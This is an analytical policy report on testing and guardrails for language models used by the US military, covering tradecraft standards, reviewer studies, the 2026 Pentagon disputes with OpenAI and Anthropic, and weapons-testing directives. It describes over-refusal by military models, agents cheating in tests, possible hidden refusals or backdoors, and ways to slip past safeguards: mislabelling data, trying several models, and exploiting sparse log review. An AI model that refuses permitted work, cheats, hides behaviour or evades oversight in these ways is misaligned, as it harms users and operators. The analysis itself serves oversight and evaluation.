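*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires all analytic products to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and sound in their tradecraft. The directive divides tradecraft into nine standards. Among other things, analysts must describe how good and credible their sources are, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from their own assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives, and explain any change from earlier judgements.

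A model can break most of these standards without producing anything that a safety filter would block. For example, it might summarise "One untested source claims that the brigade has moved" as "The brigade has moved." This summary omits the source and the uncertainty, so a commander may act on an unconfirmed claim.

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) turned the nine tradecraft standards into a scorecard for AI systems, with each item scored from 0 to 3. *PADTHAI-MM* (2024) reports that designs inspired by the scorecard could make operators consider a system more trustworthy without guaranteeing better results overall. This is dangerous if analysts check a system less carefully when they trust it.

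Tests of language models themselves have made little progress. Belfer Center (2024) asked whether AI could meet two of the standards, separating evidence from judgement and considering alternatives. An Air Force intelligence unit, in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, poses an open research question: how to verify that a model's summaries are objective, politically independent and traceable to their sources. No published study appears to have scored a current model's reports against the whole directive.

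Traceability is probably the easiest of the three to test. Software or a second analyst can compare each claim with the passage it cites, which would expose an invented source. But this check would miss last year's list of depots with this year's date on it, because the claim would still match the document.

Researchers could test political independence by swapping the countries in otherwise identical reports, much as Jensen and colleagues did with their scenarios. But some conclusions should change with the country. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which is a legitimate reason to reach a different conclusion. Human graders might disagree about such cases. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* questions whether the directive is adequate for judging reports written by people, so researchers testing a model should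 use several graders and publish how often they agree.

### Reviewers who defer, and reviewers who don't

Since filters miss bad advice, the usual safeguard is a person who approves or rejects the model's advice. This check can fail if the person relies on the machine too much (automation bias) or rejects its good advice (algorithm aversion). Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of aversion. By their account, the American warship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

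In one experiment, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong answer in 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and the public in 18.2% (15.0–21.3%).

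The cadets' low rate may make human review look better than it is. Participants who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm had no correct answer to abandon, so if the calculation includes them, the rate among those who were right at first must be higher.

The study's figure for aversion has a similar problem. It counts cadets as rejecting correct advice in about 44% of trials, but judging by the number of trials, this seems to include cadets who already agreed with the algorithm and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues call the measure a proxy that can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

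The task also made errors easier for the reviewers to catch. They reached their own answers before receiving advice, and the analysis of errors covered only images in which the right answer was visible. By contrast, an officer who reads a model's summary of 10,000 messages starts with the model's answer and may never read the messages. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people make more such errors with a tool that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore be less vigilant when the model is better.

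A larger study used a replica of a real targeting tool. It included two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, a co-author, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the tool than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

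People who are reluctant to approve a machine's targets may not be good at finding its mistakes. A reviewer who rejects good and bad recommendations equally often adds no information. Extra detail could also make people more likely to approve a bad target if the detail comes from the same faulty data. An experiment that tests review as a guardrail needs to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, as the West Point study did in a simple form.

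Neither experiment used a language model or reproduced a wartime workload. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with a system that could produce 50 in a day. If a proper check takes two hours, checking 50 targets a day takes 100 hours, or 13 people on eight-hour shifts. With fewer reviewers, checks would have to be shortened or some targets delayed. Early reports said that people approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, within seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong.

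A reviewer also cannot correct an omission they don't know about. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI-assisted staff work can narrow the options long before a commander knows there is a choice to make. If a model discards the one plan that avoids a hospital, the commander may carefully compare the remaining three and approve the best one. Review works better when the reviewer can see what the model left out, or when a second team prepares options without using the model.

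### Adapting guardrails or removing them

FitzGerald and colleagues conclude from their refusal tests that closed military models should have no refusals at all. They argue that military action is inherently violent and that soldiers must understand terrorism to defend against it. When they removed much of the refusal behaviour from EdgeRunner 20B, the share of veterans' questions it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, while performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. They favour deeper military training to remove the remaining refusals without that loss. Their company sells military models, which gives them a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the refusals they measured are still real.

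Under the cost rule, zero refusals is the right policy only if p stays below the threshold for every request the model will ever receive. This may be true of nearly all questions that soldiers type themselves, because most requests from vetted users are safe and refusing urgent requests is harmful. It is much less likely to be true of instructions hidden in a captured document, or of a request from an enemy who has picked up a dead soldier's tablet.

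The main reason to keep guardrails is therefore to protect the force itself. A model that never refuses can help a disloyal clerk learn where a convoy will stop, or give a suicidal soldier advice on methods. *ARMOR 2025* suggests how a force might adapt its guardrails, because it counts refusals as failures but also judges models by military rules. A model fitted to those rules would explain how to disarm a bomb and when troops may fire, but would still refuse to help someone conceal the abuse of a detainee.

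Despite their slogans, both sides want a model to answer lawful questions about violence. A developer can also relax civilian restrictions for a particular customer, as Anthropic did for the Claude models already in government use. The two sides disagree about who decides what is lawful, which became part of the contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. They also disagree about whether the model itself should ever refuse a request, instead of leaving control to access limits or a human supervisor.

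A fair test would mix ordinary requests from a unit's work with planted instructions, unlawful orders and questions from people without authority, and would report both wrongful refusals and failures to refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues measured only wrongful refusals, while most jailbreak tests concentrate on failures to refuse. Until someone measures both on the same military tasks, a commander who sets the threshold for refusal has to guess how often each error occurs as well as how much harm each does.

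## Case evidence from Pentagon use in 2026

Contracts and court evidence from the Pentagon's 2026 disputes with AI companies show who controls each guardrail in a real military deployment and what can happen when the customer objects to one. They do not measure how reliable the guardrails are.

On February 27, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would exclude Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude. The same day, OpenAI reached an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI soon claimed that this agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

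### OpenAI's layered agreement

OpenAI set three "red lines" for the Pentagon, which may not use its models for mass surveillance inside the United States, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The models run only in the cloud, with safety systems that OpenAI controls. OpenAI says it can independently verify that nobody crosses the red lines because it runs and updates the classifiers there. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are involved too. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks it.

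OpenAI says other developers, by contrast, reduced or removed their technical guardrails for national-security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. That fairly describes Claude Gov, whose monitor records risk scores but cannot block anything.

The contract is weaker than the red lines suggest. It allows the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes". It bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control, and its limits on handling private information mostly refer to existing law. OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. In the passage OpenAI published, however, the only policy with a version date is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and that date appears in a testing requirement,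 not in the clause on human control. Other parts of the contract may settle whether later changes would apply.

On March 2, after protests from the public and its own staff, OpenAI added wording that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* cites a Financial Times report that lawyers and employees remained sceptical because words such as "deliberate" might still permit surveillance that the government calls incidental. For example, an analyst searching a foreign data set for one suspect could also collect thousands of Americans' messages.

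Two days after the update, OpenAI's head of US national security policy said the terms of the safeguards were still under negotiation, with three months set aside to settle technical mechanisms and particular uses. OpenAI had already written that it was "confident that this cannot happen", referring to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. At that stage, the details of the safety stack behind this claim were still unsettled, and no outside test supported the claim.

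### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attacked the agreement in a memo to employees, which The Information published on March 4. He wrote that in military applications, layers of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

According to The Decoder, his technical argument was that a model cannot determine whether a person will review its output, whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans or foreigners, or whether customers supplied that data with consent or someone bought it in a "sketchier" way. A user may therefore get past a refusal simply by giving the model false information about the data. Palantir, the defence software company through which Anthropic served US agencies, had offered both developers a classifier to block certain uses. Amodei thought its real purpose was to placate unhappy employees.

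Amodei had strong reasons to belittle a rival that had just replaced his company, and his 20% and 80% are a figure of speech, not a measurement. But his argument is about what information reaches each safeguard, which readers can check layer by layer, whatever his motives.

### What each layer would have to detect

A safeguard can recognise mass surveillance of Americans only if it can determine whose data is involved, how the agency obtained it, how many people it covers and what legal authority applies. To recognise autonomous targeting, it must determine where the model's output goes next and whether a person will have the time and authority to refuse before a weapon is used.

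| Layer | What it has to work with | Mass surveillance | Autonomous targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prompt, documents and any labels on them | Detects it if the text reveals it | Detects it if the text describes the weapon link |
| Input and output classifiers | Usually the same text | As above, with a threshold OpenAI can change | As above |
| Logs across many requests | Volume, repetition and accounts | Can reveal scale, but not legal authority | Can reveal machine-speed use, but not what happens afterwards |
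| Cleared staff | Whatever the customer shows them | Can ask about authority | Can ask how the system is connected |
| Cloud-only deployment | Nothing, since it is a physical limit | No effect | Rules out weapons that must work without a link |
| Contract | Nothing, until someone reports a breach | Gives grounds to terminate | Gives grounds to terminate |

A model asked to list everyone in 10,000 messages who plans to attend a demonstration may comply if the file has the heading "intercepts, foreign", whether or not the heading is true. Likewise, the request "Classify the vehicle in this image" is the same whether an analyst or a missile's software sends it. For single exchanges, Amodei is right about both red lines, because the text doesn't show whether the messages are really foreign or whether the request came from a person or a weapon.

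Logs improve matters for surveillance, because a project that covers many people usually needs many requests. Suppose that the Pentagon sends a million exchanges a day through the system and that cleared staff read a random 1% of them, which would take about 21 people reading one a minute for eight hours. If a surveillance project uses 300 exchanges, the chance that someone reads at least one of them is

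1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Reviewers must also recognise the project from the exchanges they read. If only one in 100 of its exchanges contains a clue, the chance of discovery falls to about 3%. It returns to 95% if the project reaches 30,000 exchanges, which is quite plausible for surveillance of a whole population. If no exchange contains a clue, reading more of them does not help. A single request that covers a million people would also be easy to miss. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how much traffic its staff review, but Amodei's 20% still seems too low for some kinds of surveillance.

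Sampling is much less useful for targeting. A strike might need five exchanges, so a 1% sample would include at least one of them about 5% of the time, and the review would probably come after the weapon had hit.

OpenAI relies more on keeping its models in the cloud here, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon or another device in the field. Keeping models off such devices is a strong control against a drone that has to work while the enemy jams its radio, because no prompt can get around it. But it does not rule out every autonomous weapon, since a model in a data centre could receive images over a link, choose a target and send the order back. The D.C. Circuit described Claude as capable, in principle, of identifying a target, deciding that the conditions for an attack have been met and launching the strike, and none of these steps requires the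 model to run on the weapon.

The Pentagon could supply the missing information. Its databases could attach a tamper-proof label to each file stating the file's source and legal authority, and weapons could be built to fire only with a code from an officer's identity card. A simple program could then check the label or code without judging anything from the text. This would protect well against a careless or disloyal analyst, but not against the Pentagon as an institution, which writes the labels and issues the cards. Only someone outside the chain of command, such as a court, an inspector general or a developer's cleared staff with real access, could check the labels and cards themselves.

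The same objection applies at least as strongly to Anthropic's arrangement, which kept the two prohibitions in the contract but gave the company no way to observe or block a breach. Amodei wrote in a memo that, late in the negotiations, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", and that Anthropic refused because the phrase exactly matched the use it feared most. If that account is accurate, the contract's wording mattered to both sides, perhaps because neither expected a technical safeguard to settle the question.

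### The fight over Anthropic's guardrails

The dispute with Anthropic began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to commercial models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the two were discussing deploying Claude there in autumn 2025 when the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

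On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He then gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The California court later remarked that using the act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

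Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally excluded it under two statutes, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because Congress reserved cases under one of the statutes for the D.C. Circuit.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also feared hidden biases and back doors, and "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. In a later declaration, he traced this to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon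 could call them in real time to request an exception to a red line.

The Pentagon reasonably objected to the offer of a telephone call, which would be a poor safeguard during a missile attack. The fear of sabotage in mid-operation has much less support. The Pentagon did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a deployed model and that such a model does not change on its own. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government eventually backed away from the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It then relied on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

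Anthropic also argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and then secretly subverted them. The Pentagon's conduct was also hard to reconcile with its fears. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here" on a possible contract.

### Two rulings about different moments

The two courts reached opposite results, partly because the statutes have different wording.

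| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None after deployment | Shapes each new version through training |
| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
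| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

The California court found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. The ruling still allows the Pentagon to choose another supplier.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority of the D.C. Circuit, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a risk. The majority relied on evidence that restrictions built into Claude had stopped government tasks before, and that a recent dispute over Claude's use in an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

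Anthropic argued that it has no "kill switch". The D.C. Circuit majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). Katsas had raised the same concern at the hearing in May, saying that it hardly mattered whether the danger came from the current model or from the one everybody would need three months later (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

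The rulings are compatible on this technical point. A fixed model protects a customer well against sudden changes by the developer, as the California court found. That protection ends each time the customer installs a new version, because the new model may refuse different things, for innocent reasons or not.

The usual remedy is to test the new version before using it. A few thousand realistic requests would reveal a general change in behavior, such as new caution about any mention of explosives, but they could easily miss a refusal that a hostile developer had designed not to be triggered by ordinary test prompts. The theorem of Ball and colleagues makes this danger plausible, so the majority's worry was not technically absurd.

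The risk of hidden behaviour applies to every supplier, since customers cannot test OpenAI's or Google's models for it any more thoroughly than Anthropic's. The record contains no sign that Anthropic hid a refusal in a model. The refusals that the government cited, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the public version of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California said that, in a comment to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the disputed operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Media reports cited in Bot Mutiny connected the episode to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3.

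A more limited precaution would have been to keep the old version running until the new one passed its tests, and to use other suppliers for work near the red lines. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. That judgement concerns administrative burden and provides little evidence about how reliably Claude would have performed.

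Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. Henderson read it alongside the other verbs and concluded that Congress meant intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product is not committing such an act. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk being designated a threat itself.

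The America First Policy Institute, the only group to file a brief for the government, disagreed. It argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. This describes the risk correctly, because a guardrail that can stop a forbidden use can also stop a permitted one by mistake, and the commander suffers the consequences either way.

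But the argument fits OpenAI's arrangement better than Anthropic's. OpenAI runs its safety stack while the Pentagon uses the models and can update the classifiers at any time, so it could interrupt an operation, by accident or on purpose. Anthropic could not, because it lacked that access. This is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic held a veto, but it also meant that only a contract protected its red lines, since any developer with enough control to enforce its limits also has enough to interfere.

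The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's control in the contract, which may explain why it did not treat that control as a threat. But CCIA and Henderson think the majority's reading gives a contractor little protection if the Pentagon later decides that an agreed restriction is unreasonable. A developer with so little protection has a reason to set its classifiers' thresholds so high that they seldom block anything. The ruling could therefore weaken guardrails even if nobody orders their removal, though there is no evidence yet that it has.

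On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request when he wrote on November 20, and the exclusion that the panel upheld remained in force.

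### Fewer refusals and new models on GenAI.mil

While the courts considered whether Claude might refuse too much, the Pentagon was dealing with refusals in other ways, and released Pentagon documents contain a request for fewer of them. The veterans' questions in the study by FitzGerald and colleagues show why an armed force might want fewer refusals.

A developer can reduce refusals in several ways, with different effects on reliability. It can raise a classifier's blocking threshold within hours and lower it if something goes wrong. Retraining the model takes longer and produces a new version that needs new tests. The developer can also refine the rules and retrain only the classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable's biology questions. A customer that asks only for fewer refusals may get any of these changes.

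OpenAI wrote in February that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national-security work. It could remove some refusals without breaking that promise, such as refusals to answer questions about disarming a bomb. But it would probably break the promise if the model stopped checking where a file of Americans' messages came from.

ChatGPT and Grok were added to GenAI.mil in August 2026, close to the deadline the Pentagon set in March for removing Anthropic's products. OpenAI's February agreement covered classified environments, so its safety layers and staffing may not apply to ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. The platform's users need to find out separately who runs the filters, who reads the logs and which model version they are using.

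The NSA flagged Grok as a concern in a 2024 review. Developers have replaced their models several times since then, so that review is weak evidence about the Grok of August 2026, as an old clean result would be, but it is a good reason to repeat the review. In Gray Swan's more recent tests, Grok 4.7 cheated far more often than the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Those tests concerned agents that carry out long tasks, so they are less relevant to a clerk who asks a chatbot to shorten a memo.

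On a platform with several models, a user can try another model if one refuses a legitimate question, and disagreement between models can expose an error. But a user with a forbidden request can also try every model, which weakens the platform's guardrails. If three models each independently refuse 90% of some kind of improper request, at least one will answer 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). The operator can prevent this only with a filter or log that covers all the models.

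### The school strike in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system that Palantir supplies, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Decoder wrote in March that the military was using Claude extensively in Maven during the war.

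The cause of the error is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so outsiders had only the accounts of anonymous officials and a supplier with a great deal to lose.

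No one has shown that Claude played any part in the strike. It could have, because it is part of Maven, but the target may have come from an older list or from a part of the system that does not use a language model. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. His lack of knowledge is consistent with the court evidence that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, but it also means that his statement does not rule out a role for Claude. To find out, an investigator would need the logs, the exact version of each model, the target's dated entry in the database, and a record of what the approving officer saw.

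The pace of the strikes does not show that targets went without careful review. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which is too little time to review each one carefully, but planners may have prepared and checked many of them in the months before the war. If each target had needed a new two-hour check that day, the work would have taken 250 people, each working an eight-hour shift.

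The suggested causes would call for different safeguards.

| Possible cause | Safeguard that might have prevented it | Would a content filter have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| An old entry still listed the building as military | Automatic expiry dates and a fresh image before each strike | No |
| Someone raised a warning and others ignored it | A rule that any open warning blocks approval | No |
| A model left out a fact when summarising a file | Comparison with the original file | No |
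| An officer accepted the system's output without checking | Fewer targets per reviewer and planted test errors | No |

These causes can also combine. An old entry is more dangerous when a model repeats it fluently and a tired officer approves it.

The red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI defended, on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, would probably not have prevented the strike on the school in Iran either. The strike did not involve surveillance of Americans, and if a person approved it, as Amodei's remark implies, it was not fully autonomous. It could have complied with both companies' rules and passed all their safety filters.

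## What evaluation standards require

Anthropic's and OpenAI's red lines limit what the Pentagon may do with a model but don't specify how reliably the model must do the work that is permitted. Official test rules address reliability, and the most detailed American ones apply to weapons.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It does not ban such weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the pre-2023 version, points out that Pentagon policy never contained the phrase "human in the loop". The directive instead requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify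 what level is appropriate.

The directive requires the armed service that owns a weapon to verify it (check that it meets its specification), validate it (check that it does the job) and test it in realistic conditions. The weapon must work against enemies who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. This in effect requires an adaptive test, so a comparison based on fixed prompts, such as Young's study of ten filters, would not be enough.

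The directive requires testing to a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, but it sets no maximum failure rate. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds. In 2023, the directive changed from requiring measures that "ensure" weapons behave properly to requiring measures that "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, calls this a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, because even after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3/n.

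A weapon can also fail by not firing. Under the directive, any loss of intended function counts as a failure, and minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Pentagon testers therefore have to weigh both kinds of error.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review because of urgent military need. Otherwise, the project stops if the officials refuse. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against a sudden wave of missiles.

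After a weapon's first operational tests, the service has to check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The directive describes this check using "operating states". A simplified air-defence gun might have five (off, searching, tracking, firing and fault), and a team can test all 20 possible transitions between them. A language model's behaviour depends on all the text it has been given. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so testers can only try a sample.

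Before the Pentagon fields a weapon, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Pentagon could probably meet this requirement for a classifier but would struggle with Claude's weights, which Anthropic can change only by training a replacement.

Most military uses of language models fall outside the directive, which excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore doesn't cover the fuel-ordering assistant or a model that summarises intercepted messages. Targeting software is harder to classify. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator, but only as part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-driven kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a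 weapon system in its own right. Under that reading, Maven would need testing against adaptive enemies and in realistic conditions, which ought to include out-of-date target lists.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions, though there is little agreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in June 2026 how a planned revision would prevent harm from targeting recommendations made by decision-support systems.

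Newer Department of Defense test guidance covers more systems. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of "artificial intelligence-enabled" systems as well as autonomous ones. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends continuous and adversarial testing during development and describes data analysis that supports "task-based certifications".

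Certification by task would suit a general-purpose model. A unit could certify the model for fuel orders and leave it uncertified for medical summaries. But the same model will answer medical questions if anyone asks, so the unit would also need access controls that limit users to the certified task.

### "Any lawful use", within 30 days

Hegseth set different priorities in the AI strategy he signed on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Under it, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8, and use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

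The order's wording targets usage policies such as Anthropic's two bans. It does not mention classifiers or refusal training, and OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" while keeping its own safety stack. But a classifier that wrongly blocks a question about disarming a bomb also limits a lawful use, and the order doesn't specify how many such errors the Pentagon will tolerate. A model can also answer a lawful request incorrectly. The only test of answer quality Hegseth ordered was a set of benchmarks for "model objectivity", meant to exclude models whose ideological tuning interferes with truthful answers.

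The strategy also makes speed a main criterion for buying models. Suppliers should be able to get their latest models into service within 30 days of public release. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what people intend.)

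A unit can learn only a limited amount about a new model in thirty days. Suppose the logistics office receives a model on its release day and runs it beside the old one for the whole month. At 200 orders a day, it collects 6,000 trials. If none fails, the office can put the failure rate below 1 in 2,000. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, it would need five times as long. The developer's tests can supply some of the missing evidence, but they rarely use a military unit's tasks.

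A unit may have good reason to adopt a new model quickly. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's collection of old jailbreaks, so keeping the older model through five months of tests might leave the unit less safe. A month of public use also exposes faults that the developer missed, although hostile intelligence services can practise on the public version in that time. The sensible testing period depends on the task. A unit could replace a model that shortens memos within a week, but one that helps choose targets needs much longer.

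For weapons, the 30-day goal conflicts with Directive 3000.09. The directive requires a new senior review if changed algorithms differ enough from the old ones to fall outside the earlier approval. A drone that used a language model to choose targets might therefore need new approvals each time the model changed. Hegseth's strategy creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is Pentagon policy rather than statute, so the board may be able to waive its tests, though the strategy does not name the directive.

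The Pentagon still wants developers to guard their models against other users. Its under secretary Emil Michael said in June that companies must be careful about the "weaponization potential" of models such as Anthropic's Mythos (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). This is compatible with "any lawful use" if the guardrails apply to the public and not to soldiers. A developer that serves both must then test two configurations.

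### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, President Trump extended much of this approach to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The guidance presumably includes the framework for national-security AI issued with the earlier memorandum in October 2024, although NSPM-11 does not name it.

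NSPM-11 defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". By this definition, wrongful refusals and wrong answers are both failures. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. Trump gave the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. Until those methods specify sample sizes, attackers and pass marks, testers will know what to look for but have no standard for deciding when a model fails.

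He also ordered that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days, by September 3, and reviewed every year after that. Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement, and asked Hegseth what would offset those risks.

Another clause could affect guardrails more directly. It requires agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This resembles the concern that the D.C. Circuit later accepted in Anthropic's case. Read strictly, the clause seems incompatible with a developer-run safety stack such as OpenAI's.

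Government approval might solve the problem if the phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies to the whole clause, not only to modifications. OpenAI could then keep its classifiers if officials approved them and each important update. But approval takes time, and a developer that discovers a universal jailbreak wants to fix it within hours. Agencies may also rely on "contractual clauses", which can forbid a company to interfere but leave it able to do so.

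NSPM-11 requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. This penalty for suppliers' conduct gives commanders no guidance on what to do when an approved model fails a test.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | January 2026 strategy | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The service that owns the weapon, with oversight by Pentagon test officials | Users in field experiments; no separate tester named | Agencies, using methods from the Pentagon, the NSA and the intelligence director |
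| On what data | Realistic operating conditions | Usage, mission impact and objectivity benchmarks | Left to those methods |
| Against which attacker | An enemy who adapts | None named | Left to those methods, with joint red teaming by willing companies |
| How often | Before fielding and after changes | Continuous feedback from users | No interval for tests; yearly review of policies |
| On failure | Correction, or no approval | Updates, and less money for projects with poor metrics | No rule for a failed test |

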